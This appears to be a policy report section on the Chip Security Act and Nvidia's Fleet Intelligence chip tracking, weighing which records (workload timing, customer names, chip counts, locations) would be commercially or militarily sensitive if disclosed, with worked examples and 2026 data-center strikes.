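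The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for chip, software and cloud companies, objected to possible workload checks shortly before a House committee considered the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI's Mike Flynn said the bill's latest version raised the possibility of requiring "workload verification methods". He took this to mean that companies might have to tell the government what tasks American chips were running, including chips at cloud providers.

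Flynn's main concern was how foreign customers would react. Although he called allies' existing concerns about American technology unfounded, he argued that even alluding to such a requirement would add to customers' worries about privacy, and that Chinese companies would advertise their own chips as free of tracking. He offered no evidence that anyone had lost a sale because of the bill. Instead of the requirement, he proposed giving BIS more money and staff.

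Before Flynn's article, the Center for AI Safety had defended the bill by arguing that software for location pings would not let anyone see which models the chips were training, what data they were processing or what computations they were running. It also pointed out that companies already collect far more revealing data, including "power patterns that could reveal AI training schedules". It argued that customers who accept that should also accept a check that a chip is within 50 miles of where it ought to be.

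A ping needs no workload data, as the center says. But the center's comparison depended partly on customers being free to refuse the more revealing monitoring, and Fleet Intelligence was optional at the time. Nvidia now requires non-US neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, so to prove where their chips are, some operators may have to run software that collects power readings. Whether they must also send those readings depends on which settings Nvidia allows.

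"Workload verification" could cover very different things. A cloud provider might report only how many chip-hours each customer used, or an official might examine power readings for signs of training. In the most intrusive version, software would record which programs a customer ran. Flynn's objection is much stronger against recording programs than against reporting chip-hours.

Regulators might want workload data because a location check can't detect misuse by a remote customer. Asianet Newsable reports that the version of the bill the committee passed directs Commerce to study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorized transfer. Workload checks would fit better in that study than in the first set of requirements, which concern where chips are and who holds them.

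Operators could satisfy the June text without workload data, because audits, company declarations and pings don't measure what a chip computes. But the text also allows other convincing methods, and Commerce could perhaps accept workload readings as one of them, for example as evidence that a chip was still doing the same work for the same customer.

Congress may not use the June text, which a House member proposed. By November 2026, the Senate's version of the defense bill also contained the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported on December 4 that the final package could appear within days. Operators will have to check whether it mentions workloads in the mechanisms that Commerce must require within a year or in the safeguards that Commerce may add later.

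## Which disclosures matter commercially to cloud providers and AI labs

Information about an operator's chips is commercially sensitive if it passes three tests:

- outsiders can't already get it as cheaply somewhere else
- a rival, supplier, customer or investor could act on it
- it stays useful long enough for them to do so

The address of a data center with its owner's name on the gate clearly fails. Last week's power readings from site A, where the example operator rents 16,000 chips to an AI lab, may well pass all three tests.

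Outsiders can often get information about data centers if they pay enough. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model of data-center activity based on satellite images, which they use for forecasting and business intelligence. A competing vendor, SynMax, says it monitors 886 campuses with weekly images. These customers pay for facts that anyone with enough images and patience could work out. A leaked ping log or registry would therefore hurt an operator mainly if it were cheaper, more exact or available earlier than what rivals can already buy.

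### What outsiders can already find out

The research institute Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In late November 2026 it covered 96 sites, whose computing equipment could draw up to 15.1 gigawatts in total.

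Epoch AI finds a site through news reports, satellite images or its own earlier research, according to its *Methodology*. It then measures the cooling equipment, which usually stands outdoors or on the roof and is hard to hide at that scale. It uses the number and size of the fans to estimate how much power the site can draw, and checks the result against permits and company statements. It then estimates the site's computing power from the types of chip it thinks are inside.

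Each step can go wrong. According to TechSpot, Epoch's researchers cautioned that power estimates can vary by up to a factor of two depending on fan speed. The servers at site A need about 20 megawatts, so estimates might range from 14 to 28 megawatts, or about 11,000 to 23,000 chips, though permits could narrow that range.

The type of chip matters too. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one H100. Its figures work out to nearly 1,200 of these per megawatt at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, but about 790 at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. SpaceXAI mainly uses Nvidia's chips, while Amazon installs its own. Someone estimating a site's computing power from its megawatts could overstate it by half if they guessed the wrong type of chip.

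A site's user can be harder to identify than its size. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists a Nebraska site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts, and forecasts its growth to 2028. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks the entry "speculative".

Official records fill only some of the gaps. The US government publishes a monthly inventory of power plants, but SynMax points out that no equivalent exists for data centers. SynMax also warns that developers file permits for projects they never start and announce dates that slip by years, though it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells a product.

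Companies that want investors' money often publish more about their hardware. Before listing its shares in March 2025, the neocloud CoreWeave reported in its prospectus that it had more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centers at the end of 2024. A privately owned neocloud might publish neither figure.

### Rented halls and small sites

Satellites are much less useful for an operator that rents part of someone else's building. The 6,000 chips at site B need about 7.5 megawatts. If they share a 40-megawatt building with other companies' servers, the rooftop cooling equipment shows the building's total power but not each company's share. Permits and power contracts may also be in the landlord's name.

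Site A would be among the smallest in Epoch's database, where sites range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. Sites B and C would probably not appear in it, so a rival could learn something from a record of their chips that it could not learn from satellite images.

But what a rented hall contains can still become public. Globaia republishes an Epoch record for chips that SpaceXAI keeps at an Atlanta site run by the data-center landlord QTS. The record gives the street address and lists 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older A100s as of February 2025. Satellite images couldn't produce numbers that exact, so they probably came from documents or from someone who had seen them. To know what a new record would reveal, an operator has to check what is already public about each of its sites.

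### Location, chip count and growth

Operators guard a location most carefully before they build there. In 2019, the Washington Post reported that officials in Midlothian, Texas, had approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a data center whose developer, Google, called itself Sharka LLC. The head of an agency that negotiated the deal knew Google was the developer but couldn't disclose it because the company had demanded secrecy. The city named Google two months later. A buyer that hides its identity can keep landowners from raising their prices and rivals from competing for the same power supply.

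Developers often ask local governments to sign confidentiality agreements. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centers had done so. That doesn't prove that rivals could profit from the information, because a developer may be more worried about residents opposing the project.

A chip can send a location ping only after it is installed, and by then the land purchase is complete. For a large campus, the ping usually reveals nothing a rival couldn't already find. For a rented hall, it might reveal which landlord the operator uses, and so roughly what the operator pays for space and power. That is useful to another neocloud looking for a site, but the operator probably wouldn't lose a customer over it.

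A chip count is more useful because it can be combined with other figures. Suppose the example operator publishes annual revenue of $315 million. Its 24,000 chips could supply about 210 million chip-hours a year, so it earns an average of $1.50 per available hour. If its advertised price is $2, a reader can tell that a quarter of the capacity is unsold, that large customers get discounts, or some of both. Investors would want to know that before buying shares, as would customers before negotiating. The count also stays useful for months because a fleet changes slowly.

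AI labs differ in how closely they guard the amount of computing they use. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the hardware and the amount of computing used in training, citing the competitive landscape as one reason. Meta, by contrast, reported in July 2024 that it had trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta published these figures after it had finished the model. Even if a lab is willing to publish its chip count afterwards, the same number could help a rival if it leaked during training.

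Operators sometimes treat even indirect signs of a data center's size as secret. In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centers used, arguing that this was a trade secret. Water use can indicate how much heat a site has to remove. The city settled in December 2022 and released ten years of figures, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. Google has since published its water use site by site, so the information seems to have been less commercially sensitive than the court case suggested.

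Growth at a large campus is visible long before the chips arrive. At the sites in Epoch AI's 2025 survey, reaching a gigawatt took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction. Forecasts based on construction are imprecise, however. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, but its estimate in late November was 1.1 million, about a fifth lower. An identity log would give exact dates and quantities, but only after the operator had switched the chips on, so a rival planning its own expansion would rather see the chip orders.

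The log could be more damaging when an expansion is late. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year because an outside developer had fallen behind on a data center, and its shares fell about 16% the next day. If the example operator had promised a customer 4,000 new chips by June and only 2,500 had responded to a check by July, someone reading the log could learn of the delay before the operator told its investors. A competitor could also offer the customer chips that were ready.

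### Customer relationships

Companies may keep a customer's name secret, publish it or advertise it, depending on who gains from it. US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when a single customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue, but don't require it to name the customer. For the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia reported that "Customer A" accounted for 23% of revenue and "Customer B" for 16%. CoreWeave named Microsoft as the source of 62% of its 2024 revenue, because investors needed to judge how much it depended on one buyer.

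Neoclouds may also want to publicize a famous customer. In September 2025, the Amsterdam-based neocloud Nebius announced that it would supply Microsoft with computing worth $17.4 billion from a new data center in New Jersey. Its shares rose by nearly half the next day. Nebius gained from the disclosure because it chose when to make it. If a registry leak had identified Microsoft as the customer during the negotiations, a competitor could have made Microsoft a better offer.

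The price a tenant pays usually stays private even when the tenant's name is public. US securities rules require a company to file the contracts it depends on, but allow it to redact terms that are not material and that it normally keeps confidential. CoreWeave filed redacted contracts with its prospectus. Some sites are already publicly listed under their users' names, such as "Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle" and "OpenAI Stargate Abilene" in Epoch AI's list of the largest sites. Chip verification does not record prices, so at a site whose tenant is already public it would reveal little that the company has chosen to hide.

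Disclosure would hurt the example operator more if the lab's rental of site A were not already public. At $2 per chip-hour, a contract for 16,000 chips brings in about $280 million a year. A competing neocloud that learned of the contract could offer the lab a price 10% lower, saving it $28 million a year. The lab's name would stay useful to competitors until the contract came up for renewal, perhaps years later.

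Hardware sellers also keep customers' names private when pressed to reveal them. After Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center, the server builder Gigabyte confirmed shipping them to an unnamed Malaysian customer, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent illegal re-exports. If Nvidia agreed, it would name many lawful buyers to expose a few smugglers.

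### Workload timing

A data center's cooling fans indicate how much power it could use, but not what its chips did on a given day. Epoch AI estimates that data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, but that average doesn't show how use changes from week to week. Detailed monitoring data therefore has the fewest public substitutes of any of these records.

A rival lab that saw a two-month training run end at site A might quickly bring forward its own release or offer customers a long contract before the new model came out. Labs pay attention to one another's calendars. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, though Google had announced that date publicly and OpenAI may have had other reasons for its timing. A leaked power record could reveal a date that the other lab had kept private.

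The information loses most of its value once the lab releases the model. A rival could use it within a few months, but readings from two years ago would interest mainly historians and forecasters. Deleting old readings therefore protects a lab less than delaying their disclosure or never collecting them.

For the neocloud, timing matters because it reveals unsold capacity. Suppose 1,500 of the 6,000 chips at site B have been idle for a month, and a company that wants to rent 500 finds out. The company can reasonably guess that the neocloud would rather accept a low price than leave the chips idle. Bargaining the price down from $2 to $1.60 per chip-hour would save the company about $1.75 million a year. An investor could use the same readings to estimate the neocloud's revenue before the quarterly results.

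### What the chip maker would learn

Fleet Intelligence would give Nvidia much of this information, and Nvidia's interests differ from those of an ordinary regulator.

Nvidia knows what it has sold directly but knows less about chips that reached their users through server builders, distributors and resellers. It can investigate when it wants to. Tom's Hardware reports that CEO Jensen Huang said of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for suspected diversion, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A continuous record for all customers would give Nvidia much more information than a one-time count for one of them.

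Resale records would show Nvidia which operators are selling older chips and who is buying them. Used H100s compete with its new products. A sale might also mean that an operator is about to upgrade or is short of cash, and Nvidia's sales staff would handle the two cases differently.

Utilization data would help Nvidia decide who gets scarce chips. In February 2024, when H100s were hard to get, Huang told investors that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and avoid sending them to data centers that weren't ready. With Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia could see whether a customer had switched on its last delivery. Operators that start using their chips quickly might welcome this because they could move up the queue, but one with 1,500 idle chips might have its next order delayed or be unable to convince Nvidia that it needed a discount to grow.

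Nvidia also has money at stake in some of its customers. It owns shares in CoreWeave and agreed in 2025 to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds doesn't cover CoreWeave, because it is American, but presumably does cover Nebius, in which Nvidia has also invested. An investor that can see how busy a company's machines are knows more about that company than other shareholders do, and perhaps more than the competitors in which it has not invested.

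Tenant data would add the most to what Nvidia already learns from sales, because it would show which labs rent from which neoclouds. Nvidia has also invested in labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025, it announced DGX Cloud Lepton, a marketplace where developers can rent GPUs from neoclouds. Names and usage figures would help it persuade tenants to buy computing through Nvidia rather than directly from the provider.

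Nvidia also has an export-control reason to ask about tenants. According to Tom's Hardware, it has reportedly required each cloud provider to supply at least 51% of its computing to customers outside China. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* argues that enforcing a limit of this kind requires an exact record of the cards. That record would give Nvidia only the total. To check the share, Nvidia would also need reports from the providers on who rents the cards, or evidence from the tenants themselves.

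Nobody has shown that Nvidia uses Fleet Intelligence data to allocate chips, set prices or compete with its customers. But Nvidia didn't promise in its November announcement to keep compliance data away from sales staff. It says its expanded programs will allow "deep integration with the customer, partner and sales, operations and finance teams' functions". This may only mean salespeople will have to follow compliance rules more closely, but a neocloud could still reasonably ask for a written limit on who can see its readings.

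It may not have much power to insist. Even before the November announcement, Nvidia reportedly required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join Fleet Intelligence if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. His answer suggests that some companies value chips more than the privacy of their monitoring data. But his company sells hardware, and the data would come from machines its customers use.

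### The industry's objections and the reply

Industry groups have said little about these commercial risks. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms and warns that rushing to legislate them "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". This warning concerns buyers' confidence in the chips and doesn't identify a secret that a location check would expose.

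Mike Flynn conceded in DQIndia that companies have "valid commercial reasons" to pursue location verification. But he objected to workload checks, partly because of foreign customers' mistrust, and said some allies were already telling US technology vendors not to bid for contracts. If he is right about the mistrust, an operator could lose business even if nobody misused its data.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law comes closer to a confidentiality objection when it warns that attackers who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism could locate chips in sensitive business and government systems. For commercial operators, this concern applies more strongly to rented halls than to campuses that Epoch has already mapped. The center also argues that a chip's location means little without knowing who controls it, since a server in Singapore could belong to Microsoft's cloud or to a Chinese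 shell company. Collecting customer names as well would be the obvious remedy, but it would make the confidentiality problem worse.

The Center for AI Safety replies that companies already collect data more revealing than a ping, and that under the Act, location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The second point addresses fears of government surveillance, but it is less reassuring to a neocloud that worries about its supplier, because the supplier would be one of the companies holding the data.

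The claim that operators already share such data also holds for only a small part of the market, at least through Fleet Intelligence. Even if each of the roughly 100,000 GPUs in the service were as powerful as three H100s, they would amount to about 2% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch counted worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026). Operators also send Nvidia data in other ways, for example when they ask for help with a fault. But most of the world's AI chips were evidently not in the service when Nvidia made it compulsory for some customers, even though Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that it is free. Some operators may not have got around to installing it, and others may have had reasons to keep their readings private.

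### Who has the most to lose

A large cloud company such as Google or Amazon has many customers, and outsiders can estimate the size of its biggest sites. It also designs its own AI chips. If Nvidia could see how busy the company's Nvidia GPUs were, it could judge how quickly customers were switching to the company's own chips and adjust its prices. A large cloud company can more easily refuse terms that give Nvidia this data than a neocloud can.

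A neocloud often depends on a few tenants and one supplier. Its most valuable secrets are the names of its unannounced tenants and the amount of its unsold capacity. Of these companies, Nvidia's new requirement targets only neoclouds.

An AI lab that rents its chips has the least control over these disclosures. Its provider enrolls the machines and may agree to monitoring that reveals the lab's training schedule. The lab can protect itself only through its contract, for example by requiring the provider to switch off workload readings or report them late. The lab may also want to hide which providers it uses, because a provider that knows it has no alternative can charge more.

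A lab that owns its chips can choose its own settings and usually has no tenants to protect. Its campus is probably well known, so the main thing it has left to hide is the timing of its training runs. Most of the largest labs' campuses are in the United States, where neither the Chip Security Act nor Nvidia's requirement would apply. Some large sites are elsewhere, including the fifth largest by power on Epoch's list, which is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia.

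Workload timing is the most commercially sensitive disclosure overall, because outsiders have almost no other way to get it and a rival lab could use it immediately. Customer relationships rank second and matter most to neoclouds. Chip count ranks above growth because it can expose average prices, while much of a large site's growth is visible from the air. Location ranks last. The ratings below are judgments of how much it would matter if a record reached a competitor or supplier, assuming the company has not already published the information.

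| Information | Large cloud company | Neocloud | AI lab that rents | AI lab that owns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload timing | Medium: shows demand for each type of chip | High: exposes unsold capacity | High: exposes training and release schedules | High: exposes training and release schedules |
| Customer relationships | Medium: the loss of one customer matters less | High: rivals can approach its few large tenants | Medium: shows which providers it depends on | Low: it usually has no tenants |
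| Chip count | Medium: outsiders have only rough estimates | Medium to high: reveals average prices if revenue is public | Medium: indicates how large a model it can train | Medium: improves on satellite estimates |
| Growth | Low to medium: construction is visible early | Medium: high if it reveals a late delivery | Medium: suggests when a larger model could come | Low to medium: construction is visible early |
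| Site location | Low: most large sites are known | Low to medium: rented halls may not be known | Low: matters mainly if it identifies the provider | Low: large campuses are known |

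## Which disclosures matter to militaries and governments

The example operator reserves 2,000 chips at site C for a defense ministry. A foreign military might want to know about the site so that it could attack or sabotage the building, estimate how much computing power the ministry has, or learn when the ministry uses the chips and for what. A competing neocloud would gain little from knowing about it.

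### What a foreign military could learn about site C

An attacker needs an address and a reason to choose it over other buildings. Site C is so small that a ping alone would leave many buildings where it could be. Its building may already be on public maps, with nothing to distinguish it from its neighbors. If a leaked registry entry lists the ministry as the end user, the address becomes much more sensitive even though it was never secret.

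The chip count limits what the ministry could be doing. At 40% of their peak speed, 2,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would occupy site C for about a year and a half. A foreign analyst could therefore guess that the ministry was running or adapting existing models there rather than training one of that size, but would not know for what purpose. Eight H100s have enough memory for a 400-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter, so the site could run up to 250 copies at once.

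A registry sorted by country could also help someone estimate a state's total AI computing capacity. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* puts the US share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at 75% and China's at 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. If a country has only a few large sites, the registry might cover nearly all of its capacity. It would miss smuggled chips, chips that US controls don't cover, and computing that the state rents abroad. It also couldn't show how much civilian capacity the military would take over in a war.

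An analyst would need telemetry to learn when the ministry is busy. If site C normally draws 200 watts per chip but draws 600 for three nights in a row, the analyst could tell that the ministry is doing something unusual and might suspect that it is preparing an operation. Intelligence services have long drawn similar conclusions from the number and timing of radio messages they can't decode.

Such a conclusion would often be wrong. If power surges in 12 weeks of the year and the ministry carries out operations in only two of them, an analyst who treats every surge as a warning will be wrong 10 times out of 12. A surge would be stronger evidence if ships were also leaving port that week.

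| Question about site C | Could a ping log answer it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Which building is it in? | Only roughly | A registry entry or network address |
| How many chips does it have? | Yes, if every chip answers | An inspector's inventory |
| Has it stopped working? | Yes | Telemetry |
| Does the ministry use it? | No | A registry or customer list that names tenants |
| Is it busier than usual? | No | Power or utilization readings |
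| What is the ministry working on? | No | Access to its programs, models or data |

### Attacks on commercial data centers in 2026

On March 1, 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. According to the company's account, quoted in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck", and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain.

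AWS confirmed another disruption in Bahrain later that month and linked it to drones in the area, but did not confirm damage to its buildings, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). On April 1, Iran struck an AWS facility in Bahrain. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire there, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026).

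Russia and Ukraine also attacked each other's data centers. The president of MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, told Scientific American that a Russian attack on September 23 had destroyed its data center in Kyiv (Stokel-Walker, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*). In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and then one that Sberbank, the country's largest bank, was building (Council on Foreign Relations, *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*). Datagroup, a Ukrainian telecom company, announced that a Russian missile had destroyed the equipment at one of its data centers on October 19 (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, 2026).

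Other reports are less certain. When Iran claimed to have attacked an Oracle data center, Dubai's government called the claim "fake news", but a day later it said the authorities had responded to an incident, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. Iran also claimed in July to have destroyed AWS's central infrastructure in Bahrain, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on AWS's status page.

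Most of these buildings provided ordinary cloud or hosting services, and reports don't establish how many AI chips they held. Yandex's three sites are an exception. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that they held the company's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100s that Russia will struggle to replace.

### Would secret locations have helped?

Secrecy would probably have done little to protect the large sites. Amazon doesn't usually disclose how many data centers it has, yet Iran hit three of them in one day. Mike Chapple, an information technology professor quoted by Chan, says such facilities are hard to hide. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a post on Yandex's own website for the location of the company's supercomputers.

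Iran has also mocked attempts to hide a site. The Next Web (2026) describes an April video in which an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened Stargate UAE, a large AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. The video opens with a blurred satellite view, then switches to sharp night-vision footage of the campus, with a caption boasting that nothing stays hidden, "though hidden by Google". Blurring evidently hadn't kept the campus secret, but the video is propaganda about a project that its backers had widely announced, so it doesn't show how quickly Iran could find an unpublicized site.

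Concealment may still be useful at short range. Peter Judge, an analyst at the data-center advisory organization Uptime Institute, told Scientific American that operators could hang nets or screens to hinder aerial reconnaissance. An attacker may want to find the cooling equipment in particular, since destroying it can take a whole site offline. Chip records don't show where that equipment is. The rack maps and facility layouts that Avellar and Grunewald propose auditors collect might be more useful to a saboteur than chip records.

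Iran's stated reason for attacking the Bahrain site concerned its users. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency described the attack as a way to identify the centers' role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". AWS declined to comment, and nobody has publicly established whether the attacks affected US military work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, Air Force contractor Sean Gorman said the military keeps its more sensitive data in US-only facilities, though the attacks might have affected contractors' data.

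Iran gave the Bahrain site's customers as its reason for hitting it, though it may have been wrong about the site or may have needed a justification for hitting an American company. A registry that confirmed a defense tenant would make such a justification more convincing. It might be less convincing if the registry showed only banks and delivery apps, but an attacker wouldn't have to believe the entry.

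Tenant information also matters under the laws of war. In mitk.am's Armenian-language article *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026), Kubo Mačák, an expert on international humanitarian law, explains that a data center is a lawful military target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. He says there may be grounds to treat a site as a target if the attacker knows that it stores military intelligence or powers military AI tools.

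An entry for site C that named the ministry would help an attacker argue the first point, but it wouldn't settle the matter. The ministry might use the chips for payroll, and the same building might hold a hospital's servers. Attackers who ignore the law wouldn't need the registry's evidence at all, and Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, thinks the strikes on Russian data centers probably broke international humanitarian law.

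The locations of backup sites may be more worth protecting than those of main sites. Chan explains that each AWS region has at least three separate zones, all within 100 km of one another, so that others can take over when one fails. The March attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, and in September AWS told customers that it couldn't restore data stored only at two of the damaged sites. MiroHost, by contrast, had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and the attack affected only about one customer in 20. If the ministry had a backup for site C in a small rented hall, a registry that listed both under the ministry's name would give an attacker the backup's address too.

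Someone reading a ping log after an attack could estimate how much damage it did. Oleg Shakirov, a researcher quoted by mitk.am, said nobody knew how badly Ukraine had damaged Yandex's sites, but that the damage was presumably considerable because two of them were still offline. A ping log would allow a much more exact estimate. If site C went silent after an attack, a reader could count how many chips came back over the next few weeks. If some of them replied from a new network address, the reader might also learn where the ministry had moved them. The reader would need no telemetry or tenant names, but would have to know already which site the log describes.

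### The Strava map

In November 2017, the fitness app Strava published a world map of the routes its users had run, walked and cycled. The map combined about a billion activities and left out users' names. In January 2018, Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that it showed the outlines of military bases. Soldiers' jogging routes appeared as bright lines on a dark background in remote parts of Syria and Afghanistan, where few local people used the app, whereas in a city one soldier's run was hidden among thousands of other people's.

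Satellite images already showed many of these bases. The map added evidence that people were using them, and indicated which paths they took inside and sometimes how they traveled between sites. Hardly any of the runs would have mattered on its own. Combining them caused the harm, because a reader could compare the routes with one another and with existing maps. In August 2018, the US Defense Department banned personnel in operational areas from using location features on their devices.

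Chip records could be combined in a similar way. For example, an identity log and one registry entry are enough to reveal that 500 chips moved to the ministry's site. Remote sites stand out in both kinds of record, as the building beside the dam did earlier.

Strava's map left out activities that users had marked private, but many soldiers had evidently kept the default settings. A neocloud that installs Nvidia's agent and keeps the defaults may likewise send more data than it intends.

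The comparison fails in some important ways. Strava published its map for anyone to see, while a chip registry or ping log would have few authorized readers. A foreign military would have to steal the records, recruit someone with access, or get them from a government that already held them. Strava's tracks were also accurate to within meters and showed people moving around, which could reveal patrol routes. A ping usually indicates only a region, and it locates a chip that stays in its rack.

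Chip records could be worse in another respect. Strava's map had no names, so Ruser had to work out what he was looking at. A thief who had both a ping log and a registry could match locations to names with little effort.

Another fitness app, Polar, is a closer parallel in this respect. In July 2018, Bellingcat and De Correspondent found that Polar let outsiders see individual users' exercise histories. By tracing people who exercised at military and intelligence sites back to runs that started at their homes, the journalists could find the names and addresses of thousands of people. This was possible because each user kept the same identity from one place to another, as a chip's certificate does.

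Strava later stopped showing routes that only a few people had used. Published chip totals would need similar care. If a country has only one site with government-used chips, a national total of 2,000 such chips reveals exactly how many that site has, even if the table doesn't name the operator.

### A central database as an intelligence target

A foreign intelligence service collecting this information site by site would have to watch buildings, recruit employees or break into many companies' networks. With a central registry, it could get records from dozens of countries by breaking into one system. If the registry named end users, the service could search it for defense ministries, police forces and weapons laboratories.

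Foreign governments have stolen administrative records for intelligence purposes before. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, a theft US officials attributed to China. Most of the forms held ordinary facts about addresses, relatives and past jobs, but so many records together could help a foreign service identify US officials or find people it could pressure. In the 2024 chemical-facility intrusion, by contrast, it was unclear whether anyone had read the files.

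A registry would hold less personal information. Large campuses are visible from space, so its most valuable contents would probably be the locations of small sites and the connections between owners, tenants and places. If officials also recorded their suspicions in it, a thief working for a government that smuggles chips could learn which of that government's front companies BIS suspected.

If the neocloud enrolled site C in Nvidia's monitoring service, the readings could show when the ministry was busy but wouldn't normally identify it. If an intelligence service stole both the readings and a registry, which could include the ministry's name but not its activity, it could match the two sets of records by the chips' serial numbers.

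The ministry might also worry about who can lawfully read the records. Even if nobody stole them, a US agency or company would still know about an ally's military computing.

### What foreign governments object to

China has made the most prominent official complaint. In July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could track users' locations or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors.

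The complaint combined several fears. TRT World reports that the regulator asked about access to secure systems, but a ping would provide far less than that, since a landmark server can't read a tenant's files merely because a chip answers it. The concern about location was more reasonable. Five months later, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, which was still optional then and could verify where a chip was.

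China has its own reasons to make the complaint. CSIS expects Beijing to present even limited tracking as US overreach and to use it to promote Chinese chips. Still, if US officials knew where China's licensed chips were and how many were at each site, they would know more about a rival's computing capacity than they could learn from satellites.

Public objections by other governments specifically to location checks are hard to find. But CSIS predicts that governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may look for alternatives if they worry about embedded telemetry and US oversight. CSIS also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s US proposal for encryption hardware to which the government would hold a key. Foreign companies responded by selling rival products on the promise of privacy. However, the Clipper chip would have let officials read private messages, which is a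 much more serious intrusion than a location ping.

European governments have been more explicit about other data that US companies hold. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked a Microsoft executive whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without France's agreement. He said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened. The senators were asking about the contents of files, which a location check doesn't reveal, but a French ministry might well ask the same question about a record of its chips.

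Some governments, such as Malaysia's, want more disclosure about the chips in their own data centers. They may not mind the United States having the records as long as they get a copy too.

One answer to these objections is that, under US policy, buyers of the most advanced chips already accept reporting conditions. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, both of which have close ties to their governments. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, quotes the department as making the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and reports that BIS would monitor compliance. The Gulf states evidently valued the chips enough to proceed under these conditions.

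The reporting conditions in existing export licenses are a good answer to a government that claims any reporting would be new. They are less convincing as a defense of routine checks on every chip, because a license condition applies to one deal, whose terms the buyer can read and try to change. A general requirement could also cover chips that a neocloud bought for commercial customers and later reserved for a ministry. The public announcement of the G42 and Humain approvals gave no details of the reports, so it doesn't show whether the two companies have to disclose defense users.

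The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are. That may satisfy an American firm, but a foreign ministry would see that a US company holds the records and that US authorities can order it to hand them over. TRT World reports that security specialists think a location check can protect customers' confidentiality. A ministry would want to see how a particular design does this.

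### Classified and offline systems

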